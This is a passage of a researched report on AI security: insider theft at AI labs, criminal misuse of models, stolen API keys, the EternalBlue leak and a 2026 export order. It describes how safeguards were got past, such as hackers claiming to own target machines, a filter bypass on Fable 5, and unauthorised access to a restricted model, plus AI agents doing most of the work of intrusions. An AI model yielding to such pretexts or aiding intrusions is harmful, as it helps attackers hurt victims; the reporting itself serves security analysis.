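Training would suffer most from the limits on data. When a company trains one model at several sites, the sites have to keep exchanging corrections to the weights, and an uncompressed set of corrections is about as large as the model. A connection of 1 megabit per second carries 10.8 gigabytes a day, or 0.4 per cent of one set for a model of 2.8 terabytes. Thiergart and colleagues admit that such training may be impossible under their rules. As a speculative alternative, they suggest exchanging corrections once a day on storage devices. They also leave open whether encrypted long-distance connections could ever be secure enough against a state to allow a faster link.

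Thiergart said in her talk that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Security clearances take too long for the industry, many of its engineers are not American citizens, and few want to move to a data centre in the desert. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff thoroughly enough without government help. Employees with access pose a risk at every level of the scale.

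An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for using its development computers, ynet reports. Chinese open-weight models trail at hacking by four to seven months, so six weeks is about a fifth to a third of that gap.

Suppose a theft would wipe out that entire lead and the delay shortens the lead by the full six weeks. The delay would then be worth it if it made a theft at least 20 to 34 percentage points less likely. That threshold is probably too high, because a delay at Anthropic doesn't slow down OpenAI, and better security will also protect later models. On the other hand, a theft would give a rival one model but not the ability to make the next, so it might not wipe out the lead.

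A company that slows down alone still loses ground to its American competitors, who may be no better protected. This is the main argument for Neuberger's view that the government should require better security from all of them. Rosen wants the government to give the companies secret intelligence about threats as well. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

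For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. A government policy to deter states from theft and sabotage ranked first, above every technical measure. Protecting weights inside chips ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof device for storing them ranked eighth. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and they disclose that it could profit from some of the recommendations. Irregular does not sell the top-ranked measure. Deterrence would do little good, however, against a theft that nobody detected.

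## Insiders at AI companies

Limiting outgoing data can delay a thief who wants a model's weights, but it does almost nothing to stop an employee from passing on how the company built the model. Insiders can also learn things that aren't written down, such as what their company plans to build next year.

Few insider cases are public. A jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026, and a former OpenAI engineer is awaiting trial over a hidden recorder. Nobody has accused either man of taking model weights, and prosecutors have not proved that either worked for a foreign government.

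### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's work on weights to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such ideas are worth a great deal. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods jump ahead by $m$ months needs only a fraction

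$$2^{-m/8}$$

of the computing power to get the same result. For a jump of one year the fraction is about 35 per cent, which would help a country short of chips most of all. A real theft would probably bring less, since no single employee knows all of a developer's methods.

A company's ideas are spread through code, documents, chat channels and the memories of everyone who worked on them, and unlike weights they take up very little space. The table shows how long different secrets would take to send over a connection limited to 1 megabit per second, assuming 3,000 bytes per page and speech compressed to 16 kilobits per second.

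| What leaves the network | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of notes | 30 kilobytes | A quarter of a second |
| An hour of recorded speech | 7 megabytes | About a minute |
| 14,000 pages of text | 42 megabytes | Under 6 minutes |
| Weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 | 2.8 terabytes | 259 days |

Some of what an insider knows isn't written down. A stolen document might describe a training method that worked, but the engineer who developed it also remembers the versions that failed and can recognise the early signs of a training run going wrong. A state that recruits the engineer can ask about all of this, and ask again when its own attempt fails.

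Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for ideas to leak. The experts they consulted rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. Employees can also accidentally leak an idea by saying too much at a conference or to a friend.

The framework has five security levels, which correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's scale for weights. The two lowest are good ordinary practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, a programme for detecting insider threats and networks divided into sections. Levels 4 and 5 involve isolated and shielded workplaces, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communications. The main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people hold all of it. RAND expects strict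 protection to reduce productivity more for ideas than for weights, because the rules have to cover people's daily conversations as well as one large file. A company might therefore protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas only at level 2.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential details of the data centres where the company trains its models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied trade secrets to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Knowing how to build the machines that train models is useful to a country that has to get the most out of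 scarce chips.

Accounts of how much Ding took vary. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, from February 2025, gives more than 1,000 files, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors spoke of more than 500 at trial. After the verdict, the department counted more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), drawing on Reuters, gives a total of 14,000 pages. Both page counts could be correct if most of the pages contained no trade secrets.

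According to the original 2024 indictment, Ding pasted the contents of Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. Google did not notice for more than a year. In December 2023 it spotted further uploads, and Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work. Later that month, Google learned that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up, and only then found the earlier copying.

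Ding had founded the start-up, Zhisuan, while still working for Google, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. Such programmes offer salaries, funding or laboratory space to researchers abroad in return for bringing their knowledge to China.

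In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, meaning theft to benefit the Chinese government. But on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to the talent programme months after the charged copying had ended. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

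On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, listing five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

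Ding's remaining convictions are for stealing from Google, and the evidence fits an engineer who wanted to get rich from his own company. News stories written since the August ruling still say he stole for China. China's government may not need to give such people orders if its funding programmes make the theft profitable for them.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with government. OpenAI traced the device to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined in July 2025, and fired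 him. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* summarises the criminal complaint, which alleges that Alfozan asked an internal productivity tool where the company's leaders and outside partners met. It also alleges that someone used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build, hide and remotely control a recorder. On 5 October, a camera that OpenAI had put in the room filmed him looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet and a second, similar recorder.

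OpenAI called the device sophisticated. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that it was a small microcontroller with a microphone, which Amazon sells for $24. OpenAI's description could still be right, because the contents of the memory card were encrypted and OpenAI recovered no files from it.

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, but not with espionage or stealing trade secrets. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) notes that the complaint doesn't explain what he wanted the recordings for. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer, William Pernik, has asked people not to draw conclusions from Alfozan's nationality.

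The alleged foreign link is to Saudi Arabia. In an October court filing, prosecutors said Alfozan was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project there. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors suggested that he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They also said a Saudi military official had paid for the tickets Alfozan's wife and baby used to leave the United States the day after his arrest. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. Pernik answered that his client had booked the trip in advance and had an interview for American citizenship on 6 November.

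The case for espionage has weakened since then. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later they told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless prosecutors think he had a legitimate reason to hold that material. The judge released him on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

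Nothing published links Alfozan to China, Russia or Iran. The case is still relevant to them because a foreign intelligence service would have the skills to plant such a recorder. Whoever planted it only had to get into a room that had no camera at the time.

In a separate case, the US Department of Justice announced the indictment of three engineers accused of stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies and moving confidential data to places that included Iran (*Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*). The announcement does not say that the Iranian government was involved.

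### Hacking tools for a Russian broker

The clearest case of an insider supplying a hostile state's hackers comes from outside the AI industry. Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its close allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker, whose customers include the Russian government. He received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

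AI companies now hold similar goods, including details of unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview found and Linux exploits that OpenAI's researchers wrote with GPT-6 Cyber. A list of unfixed flaws would fit in a text file, and a Russian or Iranian service that obtained one could use it without chips or a model, though it would need skilled hackers, which both countries have. The list would lose its value as software makers issued fixes, but until then it might be more useful to Russia than model weights, which it has few chips to run. Nobody has publicly reported such a theft from an AI company.

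### How spies get inside

One way to get inside an AI company is to apply for a job. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic, before it went public, told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so. The company also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure its employees.

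North Korea has used false applicants on the largest scale. Its IT workers take remote jobs under stolen identities, while helpers in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them online so the workers appear to be in the country. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. Most of the workers wanted wages, which go largely to the North Korean government, but some have also stolen data and extorted their employers. China, Russia or Iran could copy the method. It would work best for fully remote jobs and less well for research teams that meet in person.

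A spy service can recruit an employee who already has access instead of getting its own agent hired. In training sessions, OpenAI has warned its staff about people who might offer money, listen in cafés or try to seduce them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Mint. In one training scenario, a spy brings a child to a San Francisco playground and chats with an OpenAI employee about work. Staff also learn to wipe whiteboards, cover their screens on public transport and avoid wearing the company's logo outside the office. These precautions cost little, but most of them protect against careless leaks and do nothing to stop an employee who wants to help a spy.

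Bribery has worked at other technology companies. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, received hundreds of thousands of dollars for passing on private information about critics of the Saudi government, according to prosecutors. A court sentenced him to 42 months in prison in 2022. High salaries at frontier AI companies make bribery more expensive, but a foreign government can also offer an employee a laboratory, a senior position or an investment in their start-up. The Chinese company that courted Ding offered to make him its chief technology officer.

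### Vetting, divided offices and shared code

Vetting works best against applicants who lie about who they are. Ding gave Google his real name and began copying files three years after he was hired. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, which sells tools for detecting insider threats, argues that employers usually verify a person once and then trust them, so they miss threats that develop later. Nahum has a commercial interest in this argument, but Ding's case supports it.

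OpenAI and Anthropic have both hired people with experience of counter-espionage. Constantin, summarising a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that its head of corporate security spent almost 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI also closes off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles. Meta keeps its main AI laboratory in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

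OpenAI has had more trouble limiting employees' access to information. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters, in a story published by The Indian Express, that some staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity used to give it some protection, because a thief would have struggled to find anything, but an AI agent can now search it.

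OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store contains no model weights. It has also restricted access to sensitive research documents. In August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, one of the people said. This large commitment suggests that the earlier complaints had some basis.

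In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, criticized the company in an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with board members after a hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only chat channels open to the whole company. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense.

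Giving employees broad access to internal systems also helps outside hackers. In July three researchers from Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, then reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. They reported their findings to OpenAI. A hostile intelligence service that took over one employee's account could read whatever that employee could read, so restricting each employee's access limits the damage from hackers as well as from disloyal staff.

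Anthropic has had a similar problem. In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had reached internal chat channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic account records.

### "90% sure"

When pressed by the podcast host Patrick Bet-David, Jacob Coxon, who worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies are already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* omits the uncertainty from its headline and mentions no evidence for the figure.

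The number is a personal estimate. Coxon knows how easily information moves inside the two companies, but he was a researcher, and nothing in the article suggests he saw the results of security investigations. He resigned from Anthropic in September and has campaigned publicly about the dangers of rapid AI development. He also wants compulsory background checks and stricter hiring rules, and a high estimate helps his case for them.

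Even so, 90 per cent is less extreme than it sounds. If a company has 5,000 employees, each with the same small, independent chance of being a spy, then a 90 per cent chance of at least one spy means an average of only 2.3 spies, or about one employee in 2,200. Given what the secrets are worth, a well-funded intelligence service could plausibly have got that many spies in.

Coxon's further warning, that Beijing could use insiders to steal a model at any time, is much harder to support. An informant in the marketing department of a company that size would count towards the 90 per cent but would have no access to the weights. An informant on a research team could pass on ideas without accessing a server that stores the weights. Chinese companies' reliance on fraudulent Claude accounts also counts against the warning.

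### The dispute over foreign staff

Coxon favours hiring restrictions like those in the American aerospace industry, which sharply limit the employment of foreign nationals. Several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security weakness. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and China's security services can threaten employees' relatives who still live there.

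But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all employ many foreign nationals, and China produces a large share of the world's best AI researchers. Excluding foreign researchers would slow these companies down, and some of those researchers would join rivals. A researcher who moved to a Chinese laboratory would bring years of unwritten know-how without breaking into anything. The United States lost Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, this way. It withdrew his security clearance in 1950 over suspected communist ties, and he left for China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles.

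Nationality is also a poor test of who will steal. Williams, who sold exploits to Russia, came from one of America's closest allies. A rule against hiring Chinese nationals would have kept Ding out of Google, but also many people who had done nothing wrong.

Careful individual vetting has the same problem to a lesser degree, because spies are rare. Suppose the company with 5,000 employees and two or three spies adopts checks that catch four in five spies and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest staff. The checks would flag about two spies and 250 honest employees. If managers treated everyone flagged as a suspect, they could drive away good researchers and discourage the rest from reporting an approach by a foreign agent.

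Limits on what each person can see apply to everyone, regardless of nationality. Ding's lawyers argued at his trial that a large number of Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he took. The jury did not accept this as a defence, but if the lawyers were right about the access, Google had left trade secrets exposed to many people besides Ding.

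## Criminal groups, and how stolen hacking tools have spread before

Careless access rules like the ones that helped Ding also help criminals, who break into companies mainly with exposed passwords and keys. AI has made these break-ins much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic described several clusters of extortionists that it had banned from Claude and tracks together as GTG-50014. It suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a loose collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. Büyükkaya, writing for the security company EclecticIQ, reports that the collective's leader sells stolen datasets for more than $1 million per company.

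### What the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took

One French-speaking member had ten rented servers download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for access keys that programmers had left inside by mistake. Other members tricked employees into letting them in. Once inside, they looked first for customer data.

They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company for a ransom. They also reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They claimed they could control the electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, though Anthropic does not say whether they could.

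Software suppliers were especially useful victims because they hold their customers' data. After breaching one, an affiliate extracted the data of about 200 customer organisations. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for the cloud accounts of over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic writes that AI agents did "nearly all of the work". In another case, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours.

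These figures in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* each describe a single breach, so they may not be typical of the whole operation. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the agents' share or say how long a skilled person would have needed for the three-hour takeover. People also decided how to make money from what they stole.

The affiliates also stole their victims' AI access keys and switched to using them for their own hacking. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed another company and worked on a website selling stolen payment cards.

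### Where criminals get strong models

There is now a market for such keys. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a collection of stolen data released on the messaging service Telegram in August. It came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and included dozens of working API keys and thousands of session tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in to a website. A thief with a valid session token can get into the account without the password or the second login code. Kirk, who works for the login-security company Okta, mentions one customer billed $25,000 for AI use they had not authorised, and another organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud.

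Google found that average prices for stolen accounts with Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools had more than doubled in 2026 (Mitchell 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). A group Google calls UNC6780 collects logins for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

Criminals who don't want to steal access to AI models can buy it from a reseller. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* examines Poison Claude, which opens or buys cloud accounts that come with free credit and sells access at 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 872 active users. Buyers take some risk, because the reseller can read everything they send. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic tracks sold "Claude" access that connected customers to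 a different model, and stole their real Claude logins.

Downloading an open-weight model avoids both problems. Researchers at the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 found that hackers linked to the Chinese state favour DeepSeek's models, which are cheap to run and have weak safeguards (NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*). Criminals have the same reasons to choose them.

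The safeguards on public models don't seem to stop much ordinary crime anyway. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security arm, recovered logs that AI tools had left on hackers' computers. Their *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that most of the hackers needed no clever tricks to get past the safeguards, and often only had to tell the model that they owned the machines or were taking part in a hacking contest. One hacker met resistance, switched to a model without safeguards and completed the task.

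### Attempts to reach the restricted models

Poison Claude sold Opus and Sonnet models, which Anthropic offers to everyone. Reaching the restricted models is harder. Anthropic uses the name GTG-50020 for the Russian-speaking criminal who failed to reach an unreleased Claude model. This criminal used to break into hotel booking and payment companies and, in one case, demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of data. GTG-50020 then tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, and tried the same approach on about thirty AI companies in four days.

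A group of hobbyists did much better with Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had a login. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group combined this login with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up. They reportedly guessed the model's location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*).

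This appears to be the contractors' breach that Anthropic later described in its risk report. Bloomberg reported that the group built simple websites with the model and attacked nobody. But a criminal with a friend at the same contractor could have gained access the same way the hobbyists did.

There is also an unconfirmed report of access from China. The US government restricted foreign use of Mythos and Fable in June partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to one unnamed person cited in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Semafor could not learn which group or how it got in. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that the government acted because somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic had refused to fix it. Both reasons could be true, but no evidence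 of the Chinese access has come out since.

### What a criminal needs from a model

Extortionists eventually have to contact the victim, so they only need to keep a break-in secret until they have copied the data, which may take a few hours. A spy service wants to read a ministry's mail for years, which is why the Russian group GTG-20006 built a system to rebuild its malware after every detection. The ShinyHunters affiliates also created new logins to get back in after a victim changed its passwords, but they needed them only for days or weeks.

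Criminals can also take whichever victim is easy to hack. Suppose a model working alone gets into 2 per cent of the companies it tries. A gang that points it at 500 companies can expect about ten victims, while a state that needs one particular ministry has a 2 per cent chance. The model could therefore be profitable for a gang but nearly useless to a spy service, so criminals can start using a cheap open-weight model well before a careful intelligence service would rely on it.

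The cases from 2026 fit this. Members of the Aurora ransomware group ran Claude Sonnet through the coding tool Cursor against ten victims in April and May. The tool didn't always achieve what they asked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. Google watched another group go from breaking into a cloud account to stealing passwords on a mass scale in under six hours, with an AI coding chatbot doing most of the planning and troubleshooting.

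None of this needed a Mythos-class model. But criminals have begun to use new flaws too. Larsen reports in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that in May 2026 Google identified the first criminal group using a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop.

### Whether a sophisticated attack still points to a state

Investigators used to take a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was behind it, and a crude one as the work of amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic says this no longer works. Its best example is the French-speaking activist who, working alone and using stolen API keys, broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations linked to European politics, partly through a previously undocumented WordPress flaw.

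In the logs that Cisco Talos recovered, however, the hackers' own skill largely decided what they could achieve with AI. One novice, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic but could not repair it without the model's help. By then the model had begun to object, though it had already supplied the basic tool. Skilled hackers used the same kind of models to produce a series of zero-days. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of the criminal underground, similarly found that coding with AI became common there in 2026, but that only people who were already skilled did it effectively.

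Both accounts make sense if AI mainly replaces labour. The methods in Anthropic's cases were familiar, but AI let one person do more. A large operation is therefore poor evidence of a large organisation. It may still be decent evidence that a skilled person was involved, but that person could be working independently.

The two sources also have opposite biases. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse", and they leave out people who tried and failed. The cases show that one person can now do work that used to take a team, but not how often this happens. Cisco Talos could study only hackers careless enough to leave their logs where researchers would find them, so its sample probably contains too few skilled ones.

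Investigators can still look at who the victims are, what happens to the data and which servers the attackers use. The name on a ransom note is less helpful. Hive Pro (2026) warns that people with no connection to ShinyHunters claim to belong to it. Shared tools also make attackers harder to identify. The TeamT5 story also covers a Chinese start-up of about ten people that sold hacking software for $44,500 to $74,000 to at least four hacking groups. One of those groups overlaps with Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs.

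### The Shadow Brokers, WannaCry and NotPetya

Investigators faced a much bigger case of shared tools in 2017. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had started publishing hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It tried to auction the rest, drew very few bids, and later released more for free. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files.

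The most damaging of the tools was EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker run code on another machine over the network without the user doing anything, so a program that used it could spread by itself. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years before warning Microsoft about the flaw.

| Date | Event | Days after Microsoft's fix |
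|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first files | |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a fix for the flaw | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry spreads | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya spreads | 105 |

WannaCry encrypted the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. It disrupted hospitals across England, where the health service lost an estimated £92 million. A British researcher stopped the main outbreak within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. Estimates of the worldwide damage reach $4 billion or more, but the attackers collected only about $140,000. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

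NotPetya started in Ukraine, where the attackers had hijacked the updates of a popular accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It spread from Ukrainian offices to multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six GRU officers.

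Both attacks looked like crime, but governments attributed them to states. Both attacks used the same American exploit, so investigators could not tell from its quality who had launched them.

Hacking tools still leave Western hands, as Peter Williams showed by selling his company's exploits to a Russian broker.

### A leaked exploit and a leaked model

EternalBlue ran on ordinary computers, so everyone who downloaded it could use it the same day. Fewer people could use a stolen frontier model at first, because it needs several servers full of AI chips. The TeamT5 researchers think even Kimi K3, which anyone can download, is too expensive for hackers to run, and as of August they had not recorded an attack that used it.

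But criminals steal computing power too. In one intrusion that Mitchell describes, the attacker got into a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and applied for more graphics chips. A thief can use a lot of computing before the owner notices, as in the case of the organisation that ran up a bill of nearly $1 million.

A patch also works differently against the two. Microsoft's fix closed the flaw that EternalBlue needed on every machine that installed it. No patch disables a model, which can go on to look for other flaws. If it finds $f$ usable flaws a month, and each stays useful for $L$ months before someone fixes it, then its owner has on average

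$$S = fL$$

flaws available at any time. A model that finds two a month, each good for six months, gives its owner a stock of twelve. If software makers search their own products with an equally good model and the average life of a flaw drops to one month, the stock falls to two. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a leaked model loses most of its value when defenders have something as good. That was the idea behind Project Glasswing, and AISI describes the months by which open models trail closed ones as preparation time for defenders.

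The 2017 attacks suggest that defenders often waste that time. Microsoft's fix was more than three months old when NotPetya struck, and many companies still had not installed it everywhere. NotPetya also stole passwords from the machines it infected and used them to spread to machines that had the fix. A strong model would make slow patching more dangerous, because attackers could use it to build exploits from known flaws, as GLM-5.3-Flash has done. The 2017 attackers relied on a finished exploit from the NSA.

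A model is easier to keep secret than an exploit, however. Each use of an exploit risks giving the victim a copy. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group was using versions of the NSA's tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, and had probably copied them from an NSA attack. A hacker's model stays on the hacker's own servers, and the victim sees only the commands and exploits it produces. A state that stole a frontier model could therefore use it for a long time without passing it on.

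A criminal gang would have more reason to release a stolen model. Google's incident responders investigated a case in which extortionists stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation, then threatened to publish them unless it paid. If a gang made the same threat against Anthropic or OpenAI and wasn't paid, it could put the model online, as the Shadow Brokers did with their files after nobody paid for them at auction. Hackers in Russia and Iran could then download the model without having taken part in the theft.

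## What changes for national security

In June 2026 the US government tried to bar all foreigners from using two American AI models. The ban lasted less than three weeks. It remains the clearest test of whether a government can withhold a frontier model from its rivals, and of how the attempt harms its allies.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale, while only a few Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model with looser filters. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter suspended access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and did not explain the danger in detail.

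Export law mostly covers goods and technical information that cross a border. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how it could apply to AI models. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

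Export control law applies most clearly to model weights, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including people the company needed to fix the problem. A ban on all foreign use does affect customers, but export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software on an American server. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January that would extend the controls to such use.

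Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its other models kept running.

The government acted on a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's filters. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

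The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can rely only on Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the order could not have kept this particular ability from China, because a Chinese model already had it. The other reported motive was concern that a China-linked group might have used Mythos. That would be a better reason for the order, but Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that only one source supports the report.

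On 26 June the government allowed approved American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest new models, and staff to help test them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners too.

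The order kept foreigners off the two models only by keeping everyone off them. A nationality check would have stopped honest foreign customers but missed hackers who use stolen keys or pose as Americans. The order also had no effect on models that Chinese companies were already building, such as Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

### What allies lost

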